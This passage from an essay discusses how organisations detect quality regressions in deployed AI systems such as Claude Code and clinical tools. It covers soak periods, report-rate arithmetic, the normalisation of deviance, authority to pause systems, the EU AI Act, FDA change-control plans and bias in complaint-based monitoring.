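Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Six months later, three more faults reached users, and at first neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced them. These faults don't fairly test the promise, because they were in Claude Code's harness rather than in the servers, where the 2025 faults occurred. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its servers were unaffected. Better production monitoring might explain that, but the company does not say so.

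In 2026 Anthropic promised changes to how it tests the harness. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the company considers it safe. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the code that had caused the lost reasoning. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Because the change was already known to be faulty, the test did not measure how many false warnings the tool would give in daily use.

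Staff who use the public version notice faults that affect the way they work, but they can miss others. All OpenAI employees switched to the customers' setup during the Codex investigation of 2025, yet the company still missed the library fault that johnzfitch describes.

A soak period has to be long enough to produce reports, and few people who encounter a fault will report it. Suppose a bug affects one session in 500 and one affected user in 100 reports it. The company can expect one report per 50,000 sessions, and needs about 150,000 sessions for a 95% chance of receiving at least one. If the feedback command is easy enough that one affected user in ten reports the bug, about 15,000 sessions give the same chance.

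### Who sets the tolerance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can come to accept a growing departure from its own standards, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Space shuttle engineers found that hot gas was damaging seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. The shuttle came back safely each time, and they gradually began to expect the damage. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. They could not prove the danger with the data they had, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

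In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, but the level of risk they accepted shifted through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. Bio-creep similarly lowers the standard for a model from one approved version to the next. Practitioners can also gradually come to accept a fault. A clinician who has added the missing chest-pain instruction by hand for six months may stop reporting it, so a fall in reports does not show that the fault has gone.

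A team can guard against this by writing down the reason for each tolerance and keeping the original limit on the chart when it adopts a wider one. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest expressing the size of a drift as the number of patients whose treatment would differ. Clinicians can discuss such a limit more easily than one of three points of accuracy. Someone who works with the output should have to agree before the limit changes, because the people who run the system benefit from fewer alarms.

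Opening an investigation, pausing a system and widening a tolerance call for different levels of authority. Any practitioner's report should count toward opening an investigation. A named person on duty should be able to pause the system, since a committee that meets monthly is too slow for a dangerous fault. But switching a system off can do harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that disabling a judge that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, and they want someone to check the fallback before release.

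### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides monitoring of high-risk systems between the company that provides a system and the organisation that deploys it. Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, which can include data from deployers. A practitioner's report could inform both kinds of monitoring, but neither article requires a hospital to have a procedure for collecting practitioners' impressions. The instructions for use also give the provider considerable influence over what counts as a problem.

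Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Rotalinti and colleagues expected the last of the Act's requirements by August 2027, but they wrote before an amending law took effect in July 2026.

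In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will validate each one, and how it will reverse an update that reduces performance. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the FDA's guidance calls for sealed test data but sets no thresholds for validating AI judges. They propose that when a maker uses an AI judge's scores to select an update, it should document an independent clinical evaluation of that update under the plan.

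Such a plan covers changes the maker intends. It would not by itself detect that a hospital's patients had changed, or that an update had passed its tests but made nurses' work harder. Rotalinti and colleagues say that regulators usually hold manufacturers responsible for monitoring devices continuously, rather than doing it themselves. Abraham and Bucknall find a related weakness in rules for general-purpose models, which often use terms such as "material" change without defining them. They propose that a change in capability, a measured shift in behaviour or the replacement of a component should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation.

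### What it costs

False alarms add up across symptoms. A team that applies the six-report rule to 20 kinds of complaint, each normally averaging two reports a week, will open about 17 needless investigations a year. Most of these take little work, because the team can do a few dozen automatic replay runs before any clinician has to read notes. The team can also raise the threshold for vague complaints and keep it low for those that would be dangerous if true.

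A form that takes five minutes to fill in also takes time that clinicians could spend with patients, and people who never hear what came of their reports will probably stop sending them. The software should fill in the version, time and settings automatically, and the team should tell each reporter the outcome, including when it found nothing.

Replay requires stored inputs, which in a hospital contain confidential details. Removing names may not be enough to protect confidentiality, and removing more may also remove whatever caused the fault. A hospital can reduce the risk by running replays on its own systems and deleting the recordings once the investigation closes. A vendor that serves the public has fewer options. Anthropic, for example, kept its privacy controls after the 2025 faults, so much of its evidence comes from people willing to share their conversations, whose work may differ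 from that of other users.

Any system based on complaints also gives more influence to people who complain. Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher reasoning effort after customers asked for it, although most users had stayed on the medium setting. That may well have been the right decision, but users who were content with faster answers had no reason to write in. A team can correct for this by also asking a small random group of practitioners each week whether the system behaved differently and whether they had to change how they worked. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic did something similar when they scored their worry at the start of every shift. Because the weekly survey includes practitioners who noticed nothing, the team can calculate what share noticed a change.
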